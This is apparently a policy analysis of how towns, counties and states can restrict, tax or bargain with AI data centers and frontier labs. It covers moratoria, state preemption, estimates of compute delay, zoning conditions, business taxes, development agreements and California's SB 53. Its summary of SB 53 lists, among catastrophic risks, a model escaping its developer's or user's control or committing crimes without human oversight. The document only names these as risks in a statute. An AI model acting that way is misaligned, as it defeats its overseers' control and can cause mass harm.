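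Nine of the measures in Ballotpedia's count were advisory, so officials may ignore them, and several others set conditions or required a later vote. Mahoney therefore overstates the results in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned data centers or halted planned ones. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and a week later Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more. Mandan's measure responds to a project that has not yet gone through city approval, so its voters are in a much better position than Trenton's were.

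### When the state takes a side

A state can overrule a town that has acted in time and followed its own procedures, because the state gave the town its powers and can take them back. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, by making them ineligible under its zoning code. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). In an earlier case, Denton voters banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas within the city in November 2014, and by the following May Texas had passed a law that overrode the ban.

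The Stratos project, a huge data center campus planned for Box Elder County, Utah, won approval through the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body the legislature created to develop land connected with military bases. Inside its project areas, the authority exercises planning powers that would otherwise belong to the county. County commissioners voted to let the project in despite loud protests from residents. After that, the county had much less control than it would have had over an ordinary developer applying for one permit at a time.

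States can also help towns and counties stop data centers. New York introduced a statewide pause in 2026. A developer facing one town's moratorium can usually try the next town, but to avoid a statewide pause it has to leave the state. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide pause. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, links her veto to the growing use of local ballot measures, and three Maine communities voted for their own moratoria in November.

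Christian Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026, thinks states will not override local limits on data centers the way many have overridden local limits on housing in recent years. Housing advocates appealed to state governments because local officials have the strongest reasons to oppose new homes, while state legislators are more inclined to support growth. He argues that large majorities object to data centers, and that governors who once courted the industry are issuing orders against it. He finds more support for data centers in Washington than in the states.

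The distribution of benefits supports his argument. When a suburb refuses to allow apartments, people elsewhere in the state pay higher rents, and they also vote for state legislators. A town's refusal of Alder's data center would mostly hurt Alder's shareholders and customers, few of whom live in that state. Other residents of the state might even be glad, if they expect the data center to raise their electricity bills.

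But a state can want the tax revenue and construction jobs while most of the noise stays in one county, and Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban even though fracking was unpopular there. The preemption bills described earlier, including those in Pennsylvania, show that some legislators are willing to try. Britschgi's argument is strongest against an open statewide law, since every legislator would have to vote on it with the polls as they are now, and weaker against an arrangement like Utah's, which moves the decision for one site to a state authority few voters have heard of.

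## Do local refusals slow or steer AI development?

A county that turns away a data center decides the use of one piece of land. Some supporters expect such refusals also to slow AI development by leaving frontier developers with less compute, or to give voters some influence over what developers build with the compute they have. On present evidence, refusals may delay developers by a few weeks, and could delay them much longer if many states joined in. Refusals give voters almost no say over the models.

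### A few very large campuses

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers around the world, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest are all in the United States and have 28 percent of that power.

| Campus | Owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
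| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is due to have about two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

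Because so much is concentrated in so few places, one refusal could in principle hurt a developer badly. But these five campuses already exist, and their owners have vested rights in what they have built. A local government can still refuse a later phase or a new site. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about the risks of advanced AI, guesses that frontier training happens at about a dozen campuses, and knows of no local refusal that has stopped one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that locals in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, but that construction began weeks later.

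### How much building have opponents stopped?

Most of the estimates come from organizations that sell data on the subject. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts data centers that local opposition has blocked or delayed (*Q1 2026*). Fortune and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give the project's figures for other periods. Heatmap Pro, a market research service, counts only cancellations, and its parent news site, Heatmap, published the results in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a lower count by another tracker, Relae.

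| Period | Reported by | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Fortune | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | McLaren, for Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
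| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap's figure is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Local governments decided 11 of Relae's 16 cases, with seven formal denials and four zoning bans. In the other five, the developer withdrew.

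None of these totals measures how much compute developers lost. Heatmap compares $260 billion of cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to spend that year. The $260 billion is the full cost of projects that would have taken years to build, so the comparison doesn't show that opponents stopped about a third of the year's construction. A campus could also be counted twice if its developer proposed it in three counties and lost in two.

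Figures in gigawatts have a similar problem. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites Heatmap Pro's estimate that the 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is 23 percent of the power that Epoch AI's 99 sites can draw, including cooling, or 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect US data centers to need by 2035.

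Many projects would have been late even without local opposition. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due that year, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) puts the total planned for the year at 16 gigawatts and lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes of delay, alongside local opposition. A county that refuses a project that would have spent the next year waiting for a transformer delays it by less than it seems.

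It is also hard to know where refused projects go. Miklian writes that longer follow-up is needed to show which projects eventually go ahead and which ones developers abandon or move. Individual cases suggest that a refusal often changes little. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but it kept expanding its Fairwater campus in neighboring Mount Pleasant. Epoch AI expects that campus's computing power to double between April 2026 and February 2027. The servers meant for Caledonia may not have gone to Mount Pleasant, but Microsoft didn't have to leave the area. Masley's impression is that large AI companies seldom fight local opposition, because other counties usually want the project.

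### From missing capacity to days of delay

A hypothetical example shows how much displacement matters. Suppose the world's AI capacity would double every year if nobody refused anything, and that refusals leave it 20 percent lower than it would have been. Nine months later, developers have rebuilt three quarters of the missing capacity elsewhere. They never build the rest. If s is the shortfall as a share of total capacity, the time that growth needs to make it up is:

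delay in days = 365 × log₂[1 / (1 − s)]

A 20 percent shortfall therefore equals about 117 days of growth. Once developers have made up three quarters of it, the lasting loss is 5 percent, or about 27 days.

The 27-day delay is based on a loss that stays at 5 percent of a growing total. If towns refused a batch of projects once and then stopped, the loss would shrink as a share of the total, and after nine months capacity would be only about 16 days behind. If they kept refusing a fifth of everything planned, some projects would always be waiting for a new site, and capacity would run about 62 days behind.

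Blocking 20 percent of all capacity is also much harder than blocking 20 percent of the capacity added in a year. When capacity doubles in a year, new sites make up half the total by the end. Refusing 20 percent of them leaves total capacity 10 percent short, a delay of about 55 days if developers build none of the refused capacity elsewhere.

Faster growth makes the delays shorter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, the 117-day delay falls to 74 days and the 27-day delay to 17.

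A delay in compute need not cause an equal delay in frontier AI, partly because the leading labs could avoid the shortfall by buying a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If they had 45 percent and the supply then shrank by 5 percent, they would need about 47 percent of the remainder to keep the same amount of compute. They would have to outbid other users for it, so the refusals would mainly raise their costs. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips has already risen about 30 percent in 2026, and thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause.

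The labs may not have this room for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the top two labs started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. They would then bear most of any shortfall.

A refusal can also set back one lab without affecting the industry much. If Alder had counted on the Ohio site for half of next year's compute, losing it would put Alder a year behind its plans, while its rivals carried on. Alder might do best to rent compute from one of them, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

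### If many places refuse, or building moves abroad

The example assumes that developers can build elsewhere. If many places refused at once, developers would have fewer options, and the places still willing to host them could demand more. If refusals blocked 40 percent of capacity and developers could rebuild only a quarter of that, the delay would be about 269 days at first and 188 after the rebuilding. The 188-day delay is about twice the closed labs' lead over the best downloadable model.

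A county can't bring that about alone, but a large state might. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, more than twice as many as any other state. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data center approvals. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays, though the order left out many other projects. Abbott widened the pause to environmental permits in September, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). Ohio and Virginia have seven sites each, so if they joined Texas, developers would lose access to new land in states with 29 of the 99 sites.

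Masley cites a much smaller estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who puts the delay from one state's year-long ban at 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. By the formula above, a ten-hour delay corresponds to losing less than 0.1% of the world's capacity. Narayanan must therefore be considering a state with very little data center construction, or assuming that AI progress depends only weakly on compute, so his estimate is hard to apply to Texas.

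If developers rebuilt the same three quarters abroad, the world would still be only 5 percent short and the delay would still be 27 days, since chips in Malaysia can train Alder's model as well as chips in Ohio. But American capacity would be down by the full amount of the refusals. Voters in those counties would have kept out the noise, while their state and national governments would have lost some control over the computing. Counties can't restrict chip exports to prevent this, as the federal government can.

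### Could a permit say which model to train?

Land-use decisions depend on noise, water, power, traffic and the land itself. A permit for Alder's data center might specify the height of the walls and the hours for testing generators. Such permits rarely mention AI, so the owner could later start a frontier training run there without asking the county again.

Suppose the Ohio county approved the site on condition that nobody use it for a training run above 10^26 operations until an outside tester had examined the model. The county would first need authority for this in its zoning law. A zoning board's conditions generally have to serve the purposes of the code, such as protecting neighbors, so the county would have to explain why training a model is worse for them than running one. Courts also often hold that zoning can regulate how land is used but not who uses it, so a condition aimed at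 Alder would be even weaker.

The Supreme Court set a related test in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). A government that demands land in exchange for a permit must show that the demand is connected, and roughly proportional, to the harm the project would cause. The Court later extended the test to demands for money. A condition on training takes neither land nor money, so the test may not apply directly. But state courts usually look for some link between a permit's conditions and the effects of the development, and a cyberattack in another country is hard to count as one of those effects.

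The county's best argument would be about electricity. Thousands of chips training in step raise and lower their power demand together, so a large run can make a site's load swing sharply within seconds. A limit on those swings would have a physical basis and would affect training more than most other uses. Alder could probably comply by installing batteries and still train the same model.

Even a valid condition would be hard to enforce. The zoning officer would need access to Alder's computing records and someone who could interpret them. Alder could also do the training in Iowa and use the Ohio site to serve customers. A power cap like Trenton's is much easier to check, using a meter, but it restricts a hospital's records system as much as a frontier model. A town that wants promises about the models themselves would do better to seek a voluntary agreement with the developer.

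### Data center opposition as a restraint on AI

Some advocates campaign for data center regulation and AI regulation together. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that AI regulation "goes hand in hand with data center regulation", so that any data centers companies do build cannot serve technology that harms people. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, worries most about AI that strengthens bosses and landlords at the expense of workers and tenants. A zoning board can do little about that, so the institute defends state and local power over AI as well as over buildings. Its case therefore doesn't depend on local governments being able to control AI models through data center permits.

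Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, sees local opposition as a way to put financial pressure on the industry. He argues that AI companies need investors to believe their technology is inevitable and arriving fast, and that local fights delay the companies enough to undermine that belief. He may be right about some data center developers, which borrow heavily against future demand. The argument is weaker for a lab with paying customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter when Data Center Watch recorded its largest number of blocked and delayed projects.

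People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about whether to support local opposition to data centers. Those in favor accept that early bans will have gaps. They hope that each gap will show legislators what they left out, and that a government which has banned one thing to restrain AI will find it easier to ban the next. Those against reply that a local ban moves a data center either to another county, which does nothing for safety, or to a country where their own laws can't reach it.

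Masley belongs mostly to the second group, though he calls himself deeply unsure and rates the effect on safety as neutral to somewhat negative. He is known for correcting exaggerated claims about data centers and the environment, so he is not a neutral judge of data center opponents, but he gives several reasons that don't depend on those claims. When pollsters let people explain in their own words why they oppose data centers, very few mention anything like AI safety. A politician who supports a moratorium may get credit for being tough on AI, which would reduce demand for rules on the models. He also thinks restrictions mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while leaving the dangerous training runs largely unaffected.

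The last of these reasons is the weakest. Training and deployment often use the same chips, so a lab that runs short of capacity for customers has to choose between serving them and supplying its researchers. It may well favor the researchers, but the shortage still affects the lab. Whether moratoria reduce support for AI laws is harder to judge. New York has both a statewide pause on data centers and a law on frontier developers, but the law came first, so the state's experience doesn't show how a moratorium affects the chances of passing later AI laws.

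Masley's point about motives is a bigger problem for AI safety advocates who place their hopes in local refusals. A council that blocks a data center over electricity bills has no obvious reason to object if the developer provides its own power plant, and its voters haven't asked it to do anything about superintelligence.

### Whom does a local vote represent?

Miklian, drawing on research about housing, notes that homeowners with the time to attend council hearings have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions. A ballot includes many more residents, but it still excludes everyone outside the city limits. Trenton's 8,200 registered voters could decide on a data center whose users might number in the millions. If they refused it and the developer moved the project to another town, people there would get the noise without having had a vote on Trenton's refusal.

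One principle would leave the decision to the lowest level of government that bears its full effects. The economist Wallace Oates applied this idea to public services in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), assigning each service to the smallest jurisdiction that contains both its benefits and its costs. A rival principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, wherever they live. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, this principle implies giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

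The first principle leaves the decision about noise from Alder's generators to the county. The second would also give some weight to Alder's customers and to the next county on the developer's list. Electricity bills affect everyone the utility serves, which is usually an argument for letting the state decide.

If Alder's model could help somebody start a pandemic, the smallest area that contains all the effects is the whole world. No government covers that area, so the first principle points to national governments acting together. The second gives the county's residents a tiny say, because 8,200 people are about a millionth of the world's population. On either view, the county has no special authority to forbid the risk or to accept it on everyone else's behalf, so Alder can't treat a building permit as the public's consent to whatever it trains inside.

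Local politicians such as Julie Menin answer that somebody has to act while national governments do not. Both principles assume a larger body able and willing to decide, and where none exists, a city's rule may be better than no rule. This argument supports safety conditions better than it supports refusals. If San Francisco could make Alder test its model for dangerous abilities, people everywhere would get some of the protection, although they had no vote on it. If the Ohio county turns Alder away and Alder builds in the next one, those people face the same model a few weeks later.

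## What can a city gain through taxes, licenses and agreements?

A local government that gains little by turning developers away can still tax them or bargain with them. Taxes bring some local governments a great deal of money but hardly change what developers do. An agreement can change more, because a developer can consent to duties that a city has no power to impose.

The two main kinds of host have different things to tax: San Francisco has Alder's staff, and the Ohio county has its servers.

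### Taxing the offices

California law forbids cities to tax income, so San Francisco can't take a share of researchers' salaries or of the money they make when a lab sells its shares, as Mission Local explained when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing their share offerings. The city's main business tax is on gross receipts, which are a company's revenue before costs. A lab with large sales therefore owes the tax even if it loses money, while a lab that trains a frontier model but sells nothing owes almost nothing.

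A city can't tax all the receipts of a company that does business around the world, so it needs a formula for its share. Under Proposition M, which voters approved in 2024, San Francisco generally uses this one:

taxable receipts = 0.75 × sales to San Francisco customers + 0.25 × total receipts × share of payroll in San Francisco

San Francisco taxes information companies and most research firms at rates that start at 1 percent and reach 1.68 percent on taxable receipts above $250 million, according to the city's Treasurer. The top rate will rise to 1.858 percent in 2028. An additional tax on receipts above $25 million pays for homelessness services.

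Suppose Alder takes in $10 billion a year, with 60 percent of its payroll and 2 percent of its sales in San Francisco. For simplicity, assume the city taxes its share of that revenue at a flat 0.5 percent.

| Formula | Taxable receipts | Tax | Tax if all the staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll only | $6 billion | $30 million | Nothing |
| Customers only | $200 million | $1 million | $1 million |
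| 75% customers, 25% payroll | $1.65 billion | $8.25 million | $0.75 million |

Under the payroll formula, Alder saves $500,000 for every percentage point of its payroll that it moves out of the city. The mixed formula cuts that saving to $125,000. If the formula counts only customers, Alder saves nothing by moving its staff, but the city collects very little from a company whose customers are nearly all elsewhere.

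Alder's tax can also fall without any employees leaving San Francisco. If Alder hired enough people in New York to lower San Francisco's share of its payroll from 60 to 40 percent, its tax under the mixed formula would fall from $8.25 million to $5.75 million.

San Francisco's actual rates are higher than 0.5 percent. Alder would owe about $27 million before the homelessness tax, and would save about $25 million by moving everyone out. If its San Francisco payroll were $1 billion, as in the earlier example, that saving would equal 2.5 percent of payroll, compared with 1 percent under that example's payroll tax, so Alder would have a stronger but still modest reason to leave.

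San Francisco used to give payroll much more weight in its business taxes. It reduced that weight after the average information company filing taxes there cut the city's share of its payroll from 44 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2024. *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2026) lists remote work, a falling population and tax increases among the likely reasons for the drop in payroll share, but does not say how much each contributed.

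### What AI companies pay

San Francisco doesn't publish individual companies' tax bills, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI or Anthropic pays. The Controller's *FY 2026-27 and FY 2027-28 Revenue Letter* (2026) projects $1.57 billion in business taxes for the General Fund in the 2026–27 fiscal year, about a fifth of the fund and 38 percent more than in the previous budget. It projects another $465 million from the homelessness tax. The increase is mainly due to growth in worldwide sales, which rose by more than 30 percent in 2025 among companies that had filed their returns. AI labs presumably account for part of that growth, but the letter doesn't separate them from other companies, and a change in filing deadlines also moved some revenue into the year.

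The Controller's Office has also published an example of a large technology company with $30 billion in receipts, 40 percent of its payroll in San Francisco and very few customers there. At current rates, such a company would owe about $50 million in gross receipts tax. That is less than 0.2 percent of its receipts, so the tax would be a poor way to slow its research.

The executive-pay tax is even smaller. It applies when a company's highest-paid manager earns more than 100 times as much as its median employee in San Francisco. The rate was originally 0.1 to 0.6 percent of the company's taxable receipts, depending on the pay ratio. Proposition M cut these rates by 80 percent and exempted businesses with no more than 1,000 US employees and $1 billion in receipts, according to the urban policy group SPUR (2026). The company in the Controller's example would now owe $1.8 million.

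In June 2026 San Francisco voters rejected Measure D, which would have raised the top rate of the city's tax on companies with highly paid executives to 1.121 percent. It would also have compared the highest-paid manager's pay with that of the company's median employee anywhere. The measure would have brought in $250 million to $300 million a year. *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*, from Fox Business, reports a count with about 54 percent against.

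Even at the higher rates, the tax might not have applied to some AI labs. If Alder's median employee earns $500,000, its best-paid manager can make $50 million before Alder owes anything. A retailer with thousands of shop assistants reaches the threshold at a much lower level of executive pay.

An AI boom also brings a city fewer jobs than its tax revenue might suggest. Egan (2026), the city's chief economist, shows in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* that San Francisco companies received 60 percent of US venture capital for AI from 2023 to 2025, yet the city's technology employment fell by 17,900 over the same period. In the boom of 2011 to 2013, with much less investment, it rose by 19,800. Egan explains that AI companies employ fewer people for their size than earlier technology firms did, and that the rest of the industry was shrinking. The AI boom has affected residents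 mainly through their rents.

### Taxing the servers

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, D.C., says it has the world's highest concentration of data centers, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). It taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and equipment such as servers at $4.15, the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reports. The higher rate applies to the part of an AI data center that usually costs the most.

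Data centers should bring Loudoun County, Virginia, $1.3 billion in 2026, or roughly $3,000 per resident, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). They provide 45 percent of local tax revenue and 69 percent of its growth, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), a civic group's summary of the county's figures.

This tax revenue lasts only while owners keep buying equipment. Suppose a county assesses servers at half their purchase price in the first year and at ten percentage points less each year after that. At Loudoun's rate, $1 billion of servers would bring in $20.8 million in the first year but only $4.2 million in the fifth. Over five years the owner would pay about $62 million, or 6 percent of the purchase price. To keep its revenue steady, the county needs the owner to replace old chips or another company to build a data center.

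Alder's county in Ohio couldn't tax data center equipment as Loudoun does, because Ohio phased out its general tax on business equipment years ago. The county could tax the land and the building, but Ohio communities often waive much of that tax for up to 15 years to attract a project. Two counties can therefore collect very different amounts from data centers of the same size.

### How dependence changes the bargaining

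Before construction, a developer can compare several counties and ask each for a better offer. Afterwards, it can't easily move the building, and the county can raise the developer's taxes. Prince William County, next to Loudoun, raised its tax rate on computer equipment two years in a row. The rate rose from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100 for fiscal year 2026, and the county's budget director expected the increase to bring in an extra $18 million from data centers, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). The rate then rose to $4.50 for 2027, as a county supervisor reports in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

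The owner can bargain again when it replaces its chips, because it can install the new ones somewhere else. By then the county may have hired teachers and cut residents' taxes on the assumption that the revenue would continue. If data center revenue in Loudoun fell by a tenth, the county would have to replace about $130 million a year. A board that depends on this revenue will find it hard to impose a rule that owners strongly dislike.

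Loudoun has tried to protect itself against a fall in data center revenue. It created a stabilization fund in 2023, and its newest capital program uses more of the revenue to pay for projects it would otherwise have borrowed for. If revenue falls, a county can postpone a new road more easily than it can dismiss teachers. The board can also still restrict data centers, even though the county depends on them. In March 2025 it ended automatic approval in all districts and began to require case-by-case approval. But by then the county had most of the data centers it was likely to get, and a poorer county hoping for its first one might have been more reluctant to restrict them.

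### Paying developers to come

Many state and local governments try to attract developers by reducing their taxes. A state may exempt servers from sales tax, and a local government may offer an abatement, which reduces or cancels property tax for a number of years.

The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* puts the cost of Virginia's sales tax exemption at about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an original projection of $1.54 million a year. The committee wants to end the exemption. Opponents often compare this cost with the property tax that data centers pay, but the state loses most of the sales tax while counties collect the property tax, so Loudoun can benefit greatly even if Virginia loses money. The comparison also assumes that companies would have bought the same servers in Virginia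 without the exemption.

In 2026 the legislature kept the exemption but added a state tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that the tax could raise $600 million a year, largely from Loudoun and Prince William, and that some of the money will go elsewhere, including to transit in Arlington and Alexandria. For an H100 chip and its share of cooling, the tax comes to about $135 a year. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the tax raises useful revenue for Virginia while adding very little to a frontier developer's costs.

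Governments often pay for a decision the company has already made. Nathan Jensen (2018), in *Bargaining and the Effectiveness of Economic Development Incentives*, examined a Texas program that let school districts reduce property taxes on new industrial projects. He estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the projects would have come to Texas anyway. Unlike the company, the school district has to guess whether the project has other serious options.

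*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) compares places that won large subsidized projects with the runners-up. The average subsidy was $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 a job. Winning places gained roughly the promised number of jobs in the project's industry, but the paper finds no strong evidence of wider economic growth.

Neither study focuses on AI data centers. They employ few people once construction ends, so a subsidy usually costs more per job than it would for a factory. Developers also want sites with plenty of power, which probably makes tax breaks less important in choosing a region than they are for factories. A tax break could still decide between two counties on the same transmission line. One county would then give up revenue to take a project from its neighbor, and the AI developer would get the same data center for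 less money.

### Legal limits on taxes

A tax on a company that does business across state lines has to pass the four-part test in *Complete Auto Transit, Inc. v. Brady* (1977), a Supreme Court case. The test applies to cities as well as states:

1. The company must have a substantial connection with the place. Alder's office easily provides one in San Francisco, and since 2018 a company with enough local sales has not needed a physical presence.
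2. The tax must be fairly apportioned, so that the place taxes only a reasonable share of the business. If every city used the same formula, they must not end up taxing the same receipts twice.
3. It must not discriminate against interstate commerce, for example by charging labs from other states more than local ones.
4. It must be fairly related to what the place provides. Police, roads and other ordinary public services are normally enough.

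Apportionment, which determines the share of a company's receipts that a city can tax, causes the most trouble. General Motors sued San Francisco after the city used the local staff of Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, to tax a share of GM's much larger receipts. The Controller's Office reports that this case has settled, along with disputes involving Airbnb and Microsoft, but the city still holds $389 million in reserve for business tax claims. A lab that belongs to a bigger company could bring a similar case. A tax aimed only at AI services sold online would also face an objection under the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which forbids taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce.

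In California, a city council can't create or raise a tax without voter approval. A general tax, whose revenue the city may spend on anything, needs a simple majority. A special tax, which pays for a particular purpose, needs two thirds if the council proposes it. Appeals courts have let citizens' initiatives pass special taxes with a simple majority, which is why San Francisco's homelessness tax survived after winning about 61 percent of the vote in 2018. A proposed state constitutional amendment would require two thirds for these initiatives too, and in June 2026 the Controller's Office listed it among the risks to San Francisco's budget.

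To pass a tax that funds inspections of AI labs, San Francisco's supervisors would therefore need either approval from two thirds of voters or a campaign by residents. They could also use revenue from the existing tax. The $8.25 million in Alder's simplified bill could pay for a few dozen specialists, but the city would still need the legal power to make Alder admit them.

### Two kinds of license

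People who say that a city can license AI companies may mean either of two things. The first is registration, which gives the tax office a record of who does business in the city. The San Francisco Treasurer's *Annual Business Registration and Tax Form Instructions* explain that everyone who does business in the city must renew a registration each year, even those who owe no fee. Alder would give its address, pay what it owed and receive a certificate. Nobody would examine its models, and the city could not refuse registration on the grounds that they were dangerous.

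The second kind makes permission to operate depend on conduct. A restaurant, for example, needs a health permit and can lose it if inspectors find rats in the kitchen. To license frontier development this way, San Francisco would need four things that it doesn't get from registration: authority over the activity, a standard for passing or failing, staff who could apply the standard, and the power to suspend work.

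The hardest part would be setting the standard, because experts still disagree about how to show that a frontier model is safe. The city could borrow an outside standard, as Cambridge did with the NIH guidelines, or require a procedure, such as having an independent tester examine each model. It could charge Alder for the cost of inspection, but under California's constitution a regulatory fee well above that cost counts as a tax and needs a public vote. SB 53 also restricts local safety rules for frontier developers, so a conduct license could fail even if the city solved the other problems.

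### Agreements

A city can sometimes obtain through an agreement what it could not require. Two kinds of contract, each between different parties, are common in land development.

A development agreement is a contract between a local government and a developer. The government usually promises not to apply new land-use rules to the project for a period of years, and the developer provides something in return, such as a road, a park or affordable housing. The developer gets something like vested rights before it has spent much money. The government can ask for more than a permit condition would allow, but it gives up some freedom to change its mind. Oakland faced this limit when it tried to keep coal out of its shipping terminal.

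A community benefits agreement is usually a contract between a developer and local organizations, which promise to support the project or stop opposing it. The best-known early example is the 2001 agreement for a hotel and entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles. The developer agreed to pay at least $1 million for parks, make a fifth of the new homes affordable, recruit locally and aim for a living wage in 70 percent of the permanent jobs. The organizations could enforce the contract, and the city's redevelopment agency could enforce many of the same terms because it put them into its own agreement with the developer.

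A data center dispute in Michigan produced a third form. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township refused to rezone farmland for the Stargate data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, and in October the township settled. Related Digital agreed to pay about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects, to limit noise and to use a cooling system that recirculates its water. The terms are part of a court judgment, so the township can ask a judge to enforce them without first proving that it has a valid contract.

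The township dropped its refusal in exchange for less than 0.1 percent of the project's reported $16 billion cost. That was a low price, but small townships can't easily afford a long lawsuit they might lose. The terms protect the neighbors but do not cover the models OpenAI trains.

The Ohio county could ask Alder for more. Suppose it offered a tax abatement worth $5 million a year on condition that Alder let an independent tester examine any model trained at the site with more than 10^26 operations, and publish a summary of the results. Alder would probably agree if the testing cost less than $5 million and didn't delay its releases by much. The county wouldn't have to show that training a model harms the neighbors, as it would with a zoning condition, because Alder would have agreed to the term in exchange for money.

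The county would have to write the agreement carefully. If Alder broke its promise, the county might be unable to prove it had lost anything, so the agreement should require Alder to repay the abatement. It should name the tester or specify how to choose one, and it should bind any company that rents the building, since Alder doesn't own it. It should also cover models that Alder trains partly in Iowa. Otherwise, Alder could do the last part of each run there and argue that the promise no longer applied.

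Even a well-written agreement depends on the county having something that Alder wants. California and Delaware got safety commitments from OpenAI while the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring. A local government has similar leverage while a developer still needs a rezoning, a water connection or a tax break. San Francisco may have less leverage than the Ohio county, because a lab that rents ordinary office space seldom needs the city's permission for anything important.

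## What do state frontier AI laws reach, and what do they leave to cities?

A state can impose duties on a lab by statute, while a city usually has to bargain for safety terms. California, Illinois and New York have each passed a law that mainly requires frontier developers to publish plans and report dangers. None of these laws lets officials judge a model before a developer trains or releases it. The California and Illinois laws also stop cities from writing their own safety rules.

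### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two thresholds. The first is 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. A developer that meets it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so they would not apply to Alder if it spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing.

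The law is about catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
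- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to a thousand patients, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Yes: it covers risk assessment, security for unreleased weights and internal use |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Yes, normally every three months |
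| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes, including incidents during internal use |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new model | All, with risk assessments from large developers | No, it is due at release |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes, but it restricts only what the developer says |

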